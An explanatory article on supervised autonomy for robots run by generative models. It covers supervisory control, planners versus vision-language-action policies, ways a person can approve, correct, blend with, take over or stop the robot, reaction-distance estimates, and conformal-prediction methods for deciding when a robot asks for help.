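# Supervised autonomy: human oversight of robots driven by generative models

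## What supervised autonomy is, and how generative models move robots

Supervised autonomy is an arrangement in which a robot chooses and carries out its own actions while a person, the supervisor, can direct, correct or stop it. The supervisor may stand next to the robot or sit at a screen in another city. Engineers developed the arrangement decades before the current wave of AI for undersea vehicles and spacecraft, because people could not be on site and the machines could not manage alone. Since about 2022, many robots have begun to take their plans or movements from generative models, which learn the patterns in a large body of examples and produce new output of the same kind, such as text, images or, for robots, motion.

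Supervised autonomy lies between teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements directly, often from far away, and unsupervised operation, in which nobody is in a position to step in. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* describes this range as a continuum from direct control to long-term programs. A surgeon who operates remotely controls every motion in real time. The operator of a search-and-rescue robot sends it higher-level commands and takes direct control when the job requires it. A Mars rover's team writes a program for the whole day, which the rover carries out alone. The rover is a borderline case, since people direct it daily but can do little about a mistake until they send the next program.

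Supervised autonomy is closely related to shared control, in which the person's input and the robot's own output combine into one movement, as when a person steers an arm that holds a cup and the robot keeps the cup upright. *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* distinguishes the two by timing. Under supervision, the person gives occasional high-level commands while the robot handles continuous sensing and movement, whereas in shared control the person's input is also continuous. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and used "shared control" and "shared autonomy" as synonyms because most of the literature does. Ten of those papers used generative modelling and three used a large language model, so most of the research they reviewed concerns robots that don't use generative models.

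A single robot's level of autonomy can also change within one job. In surgical robotics, according to *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, autonomy is increasingly set for each subtask, so the robot may perform one step under supervision and the surgeon may control the next by hand. Systems also differ in who or what can change the level. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* distinguishes robots where only the person can change it, robots where only the machine can, and a mixed type where either can.

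### Supervisory control, and who has to say yes

The underlying idea is called supervisory control. Hagenow and colleagues credit it to Ferrell and Sheridan, who proposed it for settings where direct control was infeasible, such as those with a long signal delay. A person who steers an arm through such a delay soon starts moving it a little, waiting for the picture to catch up, and moving it again. If a computer next to the arm does the fast sensing and correcting, the delay only limits how quickly the person can assign tasks and learn the results.

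Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the idea underwater and examined how the operator's work depends on the degree of automation. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, described a working system called SUPERMAN, in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine did the well-defined subtasks.

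One SUPERMAN program took a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut and pressed a button to store the position. The arm then gripped, turned half a revolution and pulled. If the force on the arm exceeded a set threshold, the nut was still on, and the program sent the arm back for another turn. If the force stayed below it, the nut was free and the program ended. The program is fourteen short lines long, and a reader can see at least one way it could fail. If the nut spun without coming loose, the arm would keep turning until somebody pressed the stop button.

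Sheridan and Verplank are best known for a scale of ten levels of automation. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer acts and ignores the person. The important step for robots is between levels five and six. At level five the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level six it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. The two are easy to confuse because the person can say no in both. But if she doesn't respond, perhaps because she is tired, is looking at another robot, or hasn't understood the question, the robot stops at level five and acts at level six. Writers on autonomous weapons describe a person whose consent the machine needs as "in the loop" and a person who can only veto as "on the loop". Roboticists use the same terms, often loosely.

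A single scale for the whole robot is rather crude, since a robot can need no help in one respect and a lot in another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A kitchen robot might film the room and recognise the cups unaided, but wait for a person's approval before throwing anything away. They also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described the kind of job that results, in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do."

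### "Clear the table" with a planner and a library of skills

Engineers have two main ways to turn an instruction such as "clear the table" into a humanoid robot's arm movements, and the choice between them largely determines what a supervisor will have to look at.

One way to move a robot with a generative model is to use the model as a planner. A language model, or a vision-language model (which takes in images as well as text), chooses the next step in words or code and leaves the movement to another module. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues established this approach with SayCan, a system introduced in *Do as I can, not as I say* (2022). A language model rated how useful each of a fixed set of skills would be for the request, and a second learned function rated how likely each skill was to work from where the robot stood. *Opportunities for Generative Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Deployment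 of Human-Supervised Autonomous Robots* (Gregory and Gupta, 2023) describes the advantage over traditional task planners, which need an update for every new object or process. A language model asked for a tool from a locked shelf can produce the steps on its own: find the shelf, go to it, unlock it, take the tool, lock the shelf again and bring the tool.

Vision-language models have become far stronger since then, and researchers have returned to the idea. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) cites several projects from this year in which such a model runs a robot. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directs a Unitree G1, a commercially sold humanoid. Robots of this sort commonly have three layers: a vision-language model that reasons about the task ("System 2"), a learned model that turns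 the result into commands ("System 1"), and a controller that executes the coordinated motion ("System 0"). HomeBody omits the middle layer, so Astra directly calls skills from a library that covers walking to a place, picking an object up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it.

The researchers first tell the robot that it is a kitchen robot and should explore. It walks through the room along waypoints that Astra chooses, recording video, laser scans and its own joint positions. Astra then uses these recordings to build a 3D copy of the kitchen in a simulator. The copy lets Astra reason about places and objects outside the camera's current view.

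Clearing the table would go roughly like this. Astra receives the instruction and the latest camera image, and outputs a short phrase about what to do next, a skill (pick) and a target (the cup in this part of the image). The skill reaches, closes the hand and lifts. It can retry locally if something goes wrong, and then it returns a result. Astra uses the result and a new image to output the next call, perhaps to walk to the counter, and this continues until the table is empty. Huh and colleagues show two somewhat harder tasks. In one, the robot gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws out the milk and juice cartons that have gone bad. In the other, a person asks for forgotten medicine that is out of sight. The robot locates the right drawer from stored images, opens it with its right hand, and hands the medicine over.

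A supervisor can read much of this as it happens. If the word "discard" appears next to a full carton of fresh milk, the supervisor can object before the arm moves. A designer could also make every skill call wait for approval, which would put the person in the loop at the stage of choosing an action. But the words only name each skill. "Pick the cup" leaves out how the fingers will close and what the elbow will pass on the way. The phrases are also model outputs, so they are decent evidence of what the robot is about to attempt but weaker evidence of why.

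Some planners output more detailed instructions than the name of a skill. In BiBo, the system from *Endowing GPT-4 with a Humanoid Body*, a vision-language model translates the request into control parameters, and a separate module generates the motion from them. A person can still inspect the parameters, but probably only an engineer could picture the resulting movement.

### The same request with a learned policy

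The other way has no library of skills. A policy is a learned model that turns what the robot senses, and usually an instruction, into actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy with a pretrained vision-language model at its core: camera images and an instruction go in, and robot movements come out. *RT-2* by Brohan and colleagues (2023) and *π0* by Black and colleagues (2024) are two of the early ones. *Memory before Goal* (2026) writes a policy of this type for the Unitree G1 as

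$$\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}_t \mid I_t, s_t, \ell), \qquad \mathbf{a}_t = (a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1})$$

Here $I_t$ is the image from the head camera at time $t$, $s_t$ is the robot's measurement of its own joints and posture, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers set in training. The output is an action chunk, a short sequence of $H$ future actions that the policy produces all at once. Each action holds targets for the arm and hand joints, plus a command for the torso's orientation and for the height and speed of the base, which a separate controller turns into leg movement. The robot executes 50 actions a second. It completes all or part of the chunk before the policy uses a new observation, and this delay limits how fast the policy can react to anything, including a person.

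Many policies produce the chunk by diffusion, a method familiar from image generators. A diffusion policy starts from random noise in the shape of a chunk and cleans it up over several passes, guided by what the robot currently sees, until a usable movement is left. Flow matching is a close relative. The model learns a velocity $v_\theta$, and the robot's computer follows

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = v_\theta(x, \tau, o)$$

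from pure noise at $\tau = 0$ to a finished chunk at $\tau = 1$, where $o$ is everything the policy observes. Different starting noise can lead to a different movement. A diffusion policy doesn't have to contain a language model at all, and developers often train one on demonstrations of a single task.

Learned models already do the kind of work involved in clearing a table. In *Ψ0*, Wei, Jing and colleagues (2026) show a humanoid wiping a table and putting a bottle in a sink. But a supervisor can't check the model's commands as the robot carries them out. The average episode in *Memory before Goal* lasts 23 seconds and contains 1,155 control steps, each of them a list of targets. The supervisor has to rely on the instruction and on watching the robot move. Some designs don't even produce an internal plan that a screen could display. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes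 SENTINEL, a humanoid system that maps language and body sensing directly to low-level actions with no intermediate representation.

This makes the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues hard to apply. HomeBody chooses an action and carries it out in separate steps, so a person can intervene between them. In a VLA, one network analyzes the scene, chooses the action and does most of the execution. A person can approve the whole task beforehand, but nobody can approve fifty actions a second, so the supervisor of a VLA is on the loop at best once the arm is moving. Robots with the full three-layer stack fall somewhere in between. The supervisor may be able to read that the current step is "put the cup in the sink", but has to watch the arm for everything else.

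### Why these robots are harder to supervise than programmed ones

The operator of the nut-turning arm knew its one routine, but a generative policy can respond to the same scene in several ways. Suppose a bottle stands between the robot's hand and a cup, and half the people who demonstrated the task reached round it on the left and half on the right. A model that learned to predict the average movement would go up the middle and hit the bottle. A generative model learns the spread of movements and draws one from it, so it goes left about half the time and right the other half. That is a large part of its appeal to roboticists, but it leaves the supervisor with no single correct path to compare the robot with. Even after watching ten successful attempts, the supervisor may be unable to tell early on whether an odd-looking reach is a rare but good way of getting to the cup or the start of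 a failure.

Planners vary too. In 2023, Gregory and Gupta pointed to research in which language models' plans were sensitive to the prompt, so two supervisors who word the same request differently could get different plans. The effect may well be smaller in a newer model like Astra.

Generative models can also be wrong without any outward sign. Unless its designers add a way to decline, a policy outputs a chunk for whatever scene is in front of the camera, and the movement will often be smooth because the policy learned from smooth movements. Several samples from the policy may even agree and all be wrong. The tasks in *Memory before Goal* show one way this can happen. A cue that is the only evidence for the right action appears and then vanishes. A policy that uses only the current image has no information about which action is right, but it will reach for something anyway. A supervisor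 who looked up after the cue vanished can't tell the correct reach from the wrong one either.

A planner makes the same sort of mistake in fluent English. HomeBody's kitchen task depends on which cartons have gone bad, and if the model misreads a date, its line about spoiled milk will look just like a correct one. The readable log therefore helps mainly with errors that the supervisor can check against her own view of the table.

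A supervisor also needs to know which situations the robot can handle. A reader can work out much of this for the nut program from its fourteen lines, but a learned model has no equivalent lines to read. Generative models, as Gregory and Gupta put it, imitate the statistical distribution of their training data, and the nearest thing to a specification is a description of that data. WOLF-VLA, one of the systems in the *Vision-Language-Action Models* survey, draws on 277 hours of computer-generated trajectories across six families of locomotion task for a humanoid called RH5. A supervisor can learn from this what the developers had in mind, but neither the supervisor nor the developers can look up whether the robot can cope with a wet floor or a dog in the doorway.

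Programmed robots have also surprised their owners, because their programs rest on unwritten assumptions about lighting or friction. Learned models differ from programs only in degree, but the difference is large. An engineer can list a program's branches, but with a learned model she has to run tests and then guess how far the results carry over. The guessing gets harder as models get better at working in unfamiliar places. HomeBody did its tasks in a new kitchen without any training data from that room. People want this ability in a household robot, and it will encourage them to try the robot in other kitchens, where the supervisor may be the first to find out, with the robot already moving, that it can't handle something in the room.

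## Ways a person can steer or stop the robot, and the time each needs

A supervisor who sees a robot reach for the wrong cup can tell it so, adjust its path with a joystick, take control of the arm, or stop it. If the robot shows its plan first, she can also reject the plan before the robot moves. These interventions differ in how much control she takes and how soon they change the robot's movement, and a correction that comes too late to prevent a mistake can only help with later attempts.

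### Approving a plan before it runs

A person who approves plans sees a proposed action and approves, rejects or edits it. With a planner like HomeBody's, the proposal could be a single skill call. If the person approves it, the skill runs and the planner continues. A rejection needs to give the planner enough information to choose another action. "That milk is still good" is more useful than a bare "no", which could refer to the carton, the bin or the timing.

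The person can also supply part of the plan. Hagenow and colleagues describe systems that ask in advance for a grasp position, an order of subtasks or a clarification of the goal, and then continue alone. With a VLA, she can approve little beyond the instruction, because a robot that needed approval for every action chunk would spend most of its time waiting.

A supervisor can take her time approving an action because the robot stands still until she answers. But her approval only covers the scene as it was when she gave it. If a child reaches onto the counter two seconds later, she needs a faster way to intervene. Fixed checkpoints also take up time when nothing is wrong. Hagenow and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot that occasionally needs help with suturing. If the designers simply assign suturing to the surgeon, she has to do every stitch, including the ones the robot could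 have managed.

### Correcting the robot in words

Once the arm is moving, the supervisor can talk to the robot. An ordinary VLA takes one short instruction and may well not respond to a complaint made halfway through the task. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting a vision-language model above the VLA. The upper model receives the camera images and the person's words, and outputs a short command such as "pick up one slice of bread". The VLA, π0, turns that command and the images into action chunks.

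The upper model normally runs once a second, but it runs immediately when the person speaks. Suppose a robot clearing a table has picked up a bowl to throw it away, and the person says "that's not trash" without touching the controls. Software transcribes the sentence, and the upper model can use the current image to connect "that" with the bowl in the gripper. It then outputs a command to put the bowl down. It may also produce a spoken reply, which the system removes from the command and plays aloud. After a temporary request like "leave it alone", the person signals that the robot may return to its earlier task.

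To train the upper model, Shi and colleagues cut teleoperated demonstrations into skills of one to three seconds and had another vision-language model invent a request or interruption that could have led to each skill. They tested the system on table clearing, sandwich making and grocery shopping, with 20 trials per task and method and an evaluator who didn't know which method was running. A plain VLA did not react to live feedback, and one trained on the same invented dialogue still often went back to clearing everything. The two-level system also beat a version with GPT-4o as the upper model by a wide margin, but GPT-4o is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

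In the comparison most useful to a supervisor, a human expert typed the short commands, and the lower policy carried them out almost flawlessly. On these tasks, then, a supervisor could correct most failures with words, because the robot was usually choosing the wrong step rather than carrying out the right one badly.

When a robot fumbles a movement, a person needs a different kind of sentence to correct it. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran two frozen VLAs, whose trained weights don't change, on 90 simulated tasks, and one annotator sorted the instructions that led to failures. The robot misunderstood about half of these instructions. For example, it took the bowl in the middle of the image when the person meant the middle one in a row on the table. In roughly another quarter it picked the wrong object, and in 5 to 7% it abandoned a later step.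 In the remaining 22 to 23% it had the right target and plan but misjudged how far or how hard to move. The correction in the paper was built for these misjudged movements.

The person watches a failed attempt and writes something like "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into an axis (vertical), a direction (down), a size (more) and a time window. Software then adds a push $\delta_t$ to the policy's action $a_t$:

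$$a_t^{\text{corr}} = a_t + \delta_t$$

"More" means 50 to 80% of the largest step the controller allows. The push ramps up and back down within the window and is zero outside it, so the policy does the rest of the task alone. The VLA never receives the sentence, so this method can lower a hand by a few centimetres but can't send it to the other bowl.

It worked well for pick-and-place on a real arm whose base the researchers had moved. Successes rose from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30 in each of two conditions with familiar objects, and from 2 in 30 to 24 in 30 with a new one. Shirt folding and box stacking never succeeded, with or without help. In simulation, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Some of those recoveries may have been luck, because Kwon and colleagues did not compare the corrections with simply trying again.

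Each correction on the real arm took 40 to 80 seconds to write, so it only helps from the next attempt onwards. It can also do harm if it stays in force. Let $p$ be the policy's failure rate, $\rho$ the chance that the correction rescues a run that would have failed, and $\beta$ the chance that it spoils a run that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\rho - (1-p)\beta$$

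A standing correction can ruin more good runs when the policy already succeeds often. In one task, putting a mug in a microwave, the policy failed in 9 of 50 runs. The correction rescued 5 of those runs but spoiled 8 of the 41 good ones, a net loss of three successes.

### Blending the person's input with the policy's

In shared control the person sends movements instead of words. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tried a very simple version with π0.5, a successor to π0. The operator watches the arm and uses a gamepad or keyboard. At each control step, the computer mixes her command with the policy's:

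$$a = \alpha\, a_{\text{policy}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{person}}$$

If she sends nothing, $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy has full control. If she sends something, $\alpha$ depends on the rule in use. Under the takeover rule it drops to 0, and under equal blending it is 0.5. The cosine rule uses the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

If a person pushes directly against the policy's direction, her command gets 99.8% of the weight. A push at right angles gets half, but one 45 degrees from the policy's direction gets only about 1.4%, so she has to push well off to the side to change course even slightly. She also can't slow the arm by pushing gently in the policy's direction, because the weighting rule ignores the size of her command. Under a separate rule for the gripper, either the person or the policy can close it, so she can't make the robot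 let go while the policy is commanding a firm grip.

Zhou and colleagues ran 25 trials of each of ten simulated tasks in which they moved objects or changed the goal. On a real Franka arm, they ran 20 trials of each of three tasks: moving a marker, closing a drawer and opening a cabinet. The table gives averages over the tasks. "Input" is the share of control steps in which the person sent a command.

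| Method | Success, simulation | Input, simulation | Success, real arm | Input, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 15.0% | 0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Equal blending | 92.6% | 10.8% | 93.3% | 56.4% |
| Cosine rule | 97.4% | 30.0% | 98.3% | 62.4% |
| Takeover rule | 93.2% | 11.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Teleoperation | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A little steering made a large difference in simulation. Full teleoperation was still slightly more reliable both in simulation and on the real arm, so the benefit of blending was less work for the operator. Blending also saved time in simulation, where the blended methods averaged 11 to 13 seconds and teleoperation averaged 46, partly because the operator had to judge depth from camera images. On the real arm she could see depth directly, and blending was clearly faster on only one of the three tasks.

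The real arm also needed the operator's input more than half the time. The input figures don't include time spent watching, and an operator who steers during 11% of the steps still has to watch the other 89% to know when to start. One operator did all the trials within each benchmark, so the results don't show how much people differ. Using both a keyboard and a gamepad also complicates the comparison between rules, since in simulation only the cosine rule used the gamepad.

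Blending can help a good policy too. On a separate benchmark of five-step simulated tasks, π0.5 alone completed all five steps in 63% of runs. The cosine rule raised this to 77%, with input on about 14% of steps.

Averaging the person's command with the policy's has the same problem as averaging demonstrations. If the policy is going left round a bottle and the person pushes right, an equal blend sends the robot straight at the bottle. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the joystick command while the policy is still generating its movement. It treats the VLA's range of likely movements as a prior and the joystick command as a noisy measurement of what the person intends, and combines the two with Bayes' rule.

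π0.5 makes its action chunks by flow matching, and Song and colleagues add a guidance term $g$ to the learned velocity $v_\theta$:

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = v_\theta(x,\tau,o) + g(x,\tau,u)$$

$$g \approx \frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\left(\frac{(1-\tau)^2}{(1-\tau)^2+\tau^2}\,I + \Sigma_u\right)^{-1}(u-\hat{x}_1)$$

Here $u$ is the joystick command, converted to joint velocities and repeated along the chunk. The term $\hat{x}_1 = x + (1-\tau)v_\theta$ estimates the finished chunk if generation continues on its current course. The difference $u - \hat{x}_1$ measures how far the coming movement is from what the person asked for, and the guidance pushes the chunk toward the command. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Sigma_u$ is the assumed uncertainty in the command, so a smaller $\Sigma_u$ gives the person more authority. The factor $(1-\tau)/\tau$ makes the push strong while the chunk is mostly noise and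 reduces it to zero as the movement takes shape.

In the bottle example, an early push to the right can lead the policy to generate a right-hand reach, including the matching elbow and wrist movements. A person with a two-axis stick couldn't easily command all those joints herself. But the formula relies on approximations and assumes that she wants something the policy could plausibly produce. Song and colleagues acknowledge that local guidance can't reliably correct a VLA that has misunderstood the task entirely.

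Their system also hands over control automatically. A small network checks the wrist camera's image for signs that the hand is about to grasp or release something. If it detects them and the policy's next actions would open or close the gripper, the system suspends the gripper action and alerts the person on a screen and through the joystick. She adjusts the hand and completes the grasp or release, and then the policy resumes. She can also intervene at any other time by moving the joystick.

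Seventeen novices tried to rearrange a table to match a photograph, with a limit of seven minutes. On average, they completed 13.7% of the work with spoken instructions alone, 91.3% with Assistron and 96.3% with direct joystick control. Runs with Assistron took slightly longer than those with direct joystick control, but participants gave input, by joystick or voice, for only 56.5% of the time and reported less mental and physical effort. However, they trusted Assistron less than direct joystick control. Song and colleagues intend Assistron for people with motor impairments, but all their participants were able-bodied, so its value to the intended users is still unclear.

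### Taking over completely

A full takeover removes the policy's influence altogether, but the switch itself can cause a failure, particularly with a many-jointed hand. Suppose the robot is holding an electric drill. The operator wears gloves that measure her finger positions, and her own hand is resting open. If the computer switches from the policy's commands to her finger positions, the robot's hand opens to match and drops the drill.

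Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a gesture jump. Their remedy is to copy how the operator's fingers move after the switch and ignore where they were at the start. If $v$ is the vector from wrist to fingertip and $t_0$ is the moment of takeover, the robot aims for

$$v^{\text{robot}}(t) - v^{\text{robot}}(t_0) \approx v^{\text{person}}(t) - v^{\text{person}}(t_0)$$

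The operator starts the intervention with a foot pedal because her hands are busy. At $t_0$ both sides are zero, so the robot's hand stays where it is until she moves. An optimiser then finds joint angles that follow her movement without making the fingers collide.

Li and colleagues had operators intervene three times per run while the robot held a drill or a bread clip. Direct switching often made the hand drop the tool or release the drill's trigger. With relative movement, the grasp held in nearly all cases, and the jump in the command shrank by 99.8% for the bread clip. After taking over with relative movement, operators needed one retry in ten trials of picking up small parts, compared with eight using ordinary teleoperation. But they pulled the drill's trigger successfully in only 8 of 10 trials, compared with 10 of 10 using ordinary teleoperation.

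Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, keep the ordinary mapping and make the switch gradual. The computer stores the last five seconds of robot states, and the operator can send the robot back to a point before the mistake. A display shows her pose next to the robot's so she can line them up. After she triggers the takeover, the hand command moves from the policy's last value to hers over two seconds, and she finishes the attempt herself.

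This is sensible when a delay does no harm, which is usually the case when someone is collecting corrections for training. It's no help with a pan that is about to tip, because the blend alone takes two seconds. Going backwards also restores the robot's joints but not the objects. Zhu and colleagues had to skip this step for a task in which the hand rotates a marker, because they could not put the marker back as it had been.

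Simpler controls make a sudden switch less dangerous. A centred joystick commands no movement, so it can't conflict with the arm's current pose the way an open glove can. But an operator using a joystick may hand back control without realising it. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, the policy regains full control as soon as the person's input falls below a tiny threshold, which happens if the operator lets go of the stick to think.

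### Stopping

A person who wants the robot to do nothing therefore needs a separate control. A stop button sends one signal, which should go to the motor controller without passing through the learned model. But if a spoken "stop" takes the route that Shi and colleagues use for other speech, software has to transcribe it, the upper model has to produce a suitable command, and the lower policy has to carry out that command by stopping the robot, and any of these steps can fail.

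Control should return to the model only when the person deliberately restarts the robot. The computer also needs to discard the rest of the old chunk and take a new picture, or the arm will continue a movement planned for a scene that may have changed. Stopping can also cause harm. A two-legged humanoid that loses power falls over, and an arm that freezes with a kettle tilted over a cup keeps pouring, so a supervisor has to know whether her button cuts the power, holds the pose or moves the robot to a safer position.

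### How far the hand travels before anything changes

Some distance always passes between the start of a fault and the robot's response. A rough estimate is

$$d \approx v\,(t_{\text{see}} + t_{\text{react}} + t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{chunk}} + t_{\text{brake}})$$

where $v$ is the speed of the hand. The times cover how long the fault takes to become visible, how long the person takes to react, the delay in the connection, the part of the chunk that nobody can cancel, and braking.

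The robot of Zhu and colleagues executes a chunk of 25 actions at 30 per second before it takes a new observation. Each chunk lasts about 0.83 seconds, so a new instruction that arrives at a random moment waits about 0.4 seconds on average. The other delays, in round numbers for illustration, are 0.2 seconds for the fault to show, 0.6 for an alert person to react, 0.1 for the link and 0.2 for braking. A distracted person could take far longer. The total is 1.5 seconds, in which a robot hand moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 0.75 metres, roughly the width of a kitchen counter. The exact distance is slightly shorter because the hand slows as it brakes.

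The delay depends considerably on how a command enters the system. An intervention that overrides the policy's output doesn't have to wait for a new chunk. Blending, for example, changes each action just before execution. Song and colleagues' guidance does have to wait for a new chunk, but only for about 0.1 seconds, because the system updates 15 times a second. A spoken correction has to wait for the person to finish the sentence as well as for a new chunk. The table's figure includes an assumed one second for the sentence but leaves out the time the upper model needs.

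| Intervention | Delay added to the other 1.1 s | Total | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | robot waits | – | 0 m |
| Stop, takeover or blending that overrides the chunk | about 0 s | 1.1 s | 0.55 m |
| Joystick guidance, 15 updates a second | 0.1 s | 1.2 s | 0.60 m |
| New instruction that waits for the chunk to end | 0.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.75 m |
| Spoken correction | 1.4 s | 2.5 s | 1.25 m |

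A moving robot's hand travels over half a metre before even the fastest intervention takes effect, mostly while the person is noticing the problem and reacting. Faster computers can't shorten that reaction time, but a slower robot travels less far during it. Zhou and colleagues limited teleoperation to about 0.2 metres a second, and at that speed the hand travels 0.3 metres during the 1.5-second delay.

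A watching person can therefore prevent harm that develops slowly and in plain view. If the robot sets off across the room towards the wrong cupboard, or reaches slowly for the wrong carton, she has several seconds to object. She can also correct mistakes that are easy to undo, like a cup in the wrong place, because a delay does little harm. She can also anticipate repeated mistakes. After three missed grasps in the same spot, she can have her hand on the stick before the fourth.

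A supervisor can't prevent harm that happens faster than she can respond. A glass that slips from the gripper at counter height reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, before she has reacted. She is too slow to help when the fingers squeeze too hard, or when a person steps in front of a hand that is 30 centimetres away and moving at half a metre a second. She also can't prevent harm from things she doesn't see, such as a build-up of force inside a drawer or a reach that looks correct but relies on a cue she missed.

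Designers can give the supervisor time to prevent some accidents by making the robot wait. Song and colleagues' system can pause the gripper before a release, so that if the supervisor responds slowly, the robot keeps holding a pen instead of dropping it. This only works if the system recognises the risky moment, and its camera network classified 81.2% of test images correctly. When the robot's hand is already close to someone, protection has to come from low speed and force, distance, or an engineered protective stop that acts without waiting for the supervisor.

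## Planners that ask a person before acting

A supervisor who has to approve every step will mostly answer "yes". She would save a lot of effort if the robot asked only about the steps it was likely to get wrong. The planner's own confidence isn't a reliable guide to which steps those are, because language models often give wrong answers with high confidence.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that compares the language model's confidence in each option for the robot's next step with a threshold. The robot asks a person unless exactly one option passes. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to keep the error rate on new cases of the same kind below a chosen level.

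### From a list of options to a question

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model receives the instruction and a text description of the counter, and proposes four next steps that differ in meaning. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. The model must then answer with the letter of the correct option, from A to E, and KnowNo reads the probability of each letter.

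The planner scores a single letter for each option because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length, so a long option can look unlikely just because it is long. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences on instructions with vague quantities, the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time when they scored letters.

These probabilities still need correcting, since a confidence of 0.6 could turn out to be right nine times in ten or four times in ten. The developers therefore collect $N$ calibration cases for which they know the correct option, and give each case a nonconformity score:

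$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the situation with its list of options, $y_i$ is the correct option, and $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's confidence in it. A high score means that the model gave the correct option little confidence. If the developers accept an error rate $\varepsilon$, they sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, rounding $k$ up to a whole number:

$$\hat q = \kappa_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

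In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence is high enough:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q \,\}$$

With 19 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.75, the planner keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.25. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55, the metal bowl gets 0.30, and the other three options share the remaining 0.15, the planner keeps both bowls and the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl gets 0.80 and the metal bowl 0.12, only the plastic bowl is kept and the robot goes ahead without asking.

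The person picks from the remaining options. If "not listed" is among them and is correct, she supplies the action herself. If the correct option is missing, she halts the robot.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The correct option stays in the set if the score falls in the lowest 18 places, which happens with probability 18/20. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model gives correct options low confidence, which raises $\hat q$, puts more options in the set and makes the robot ask more often.

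However, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, and the rate for the one they have may be lower. With 19 cases, about one calibration set in twelve gives a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and aimed slightly higher than their stated target, so that the target would hold with 99% probability for the calibration set they had. Labelling 400 single-step cases took them about an hour and a half.

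### Plans with several steps

If each of five steps independently has a 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time. Steps in a robot's plan aren't independent either, because what the robot finds at step three depends on what it did at step two. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole sequence as one calibration case and score it by its weakest step:

$$f(\bar x)_{\bar y} = \min_t f(x^t)_{y^t}$$

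If the correct actions in a three-step task got confidences of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35, the sequence gets the lowest, 0.35, and its nonconformity score is 0.65. The threshold from these sequence scores then applies to each step as the robot reaches it. If the correct action with the lowest confidence passes the threshold, all the correct actions do, so the chosen error rate applies to the whole task. As long as the correct action is in the set, the robot takes it, alone or with help, and stays in situations that the calibration sequences covered.

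The price is more questions. A single doubtful step in each calibration sequence pulls the threshold down for every step of later tasks.

### How much help the robot needed

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo mainly with Simple Set, which uses the same probabilities without calibrating them. Simple Set adds options in order of confidence until their total probability passes a chosen level. In a simulated table-top task with instructions that were vague about colours, quantities and positions, KnowNo came closest overall to the target of 85% success. Its advantage over Simple Set grew as the instructions became vaguer, and at some success levels it needed up to 24% less help.

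The researchers also ran two tests on real robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched objects, put them away or threw them out. The researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation, so the two methods differ mostly in how much help they ask for.

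| Measure | KnowNo | Simple Set | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: correct plan (target 75%) | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Sorting food: task completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Sorting food: steps with a question | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Sorting food: attempts with a question | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Kitchen: correct plan (target 85%) | 87% | 87% | 62% |
| Kitchen: task completed | 76% | 75% | 51% |
| Kitchen: attempts with a question | 67% | 81% | 0% |

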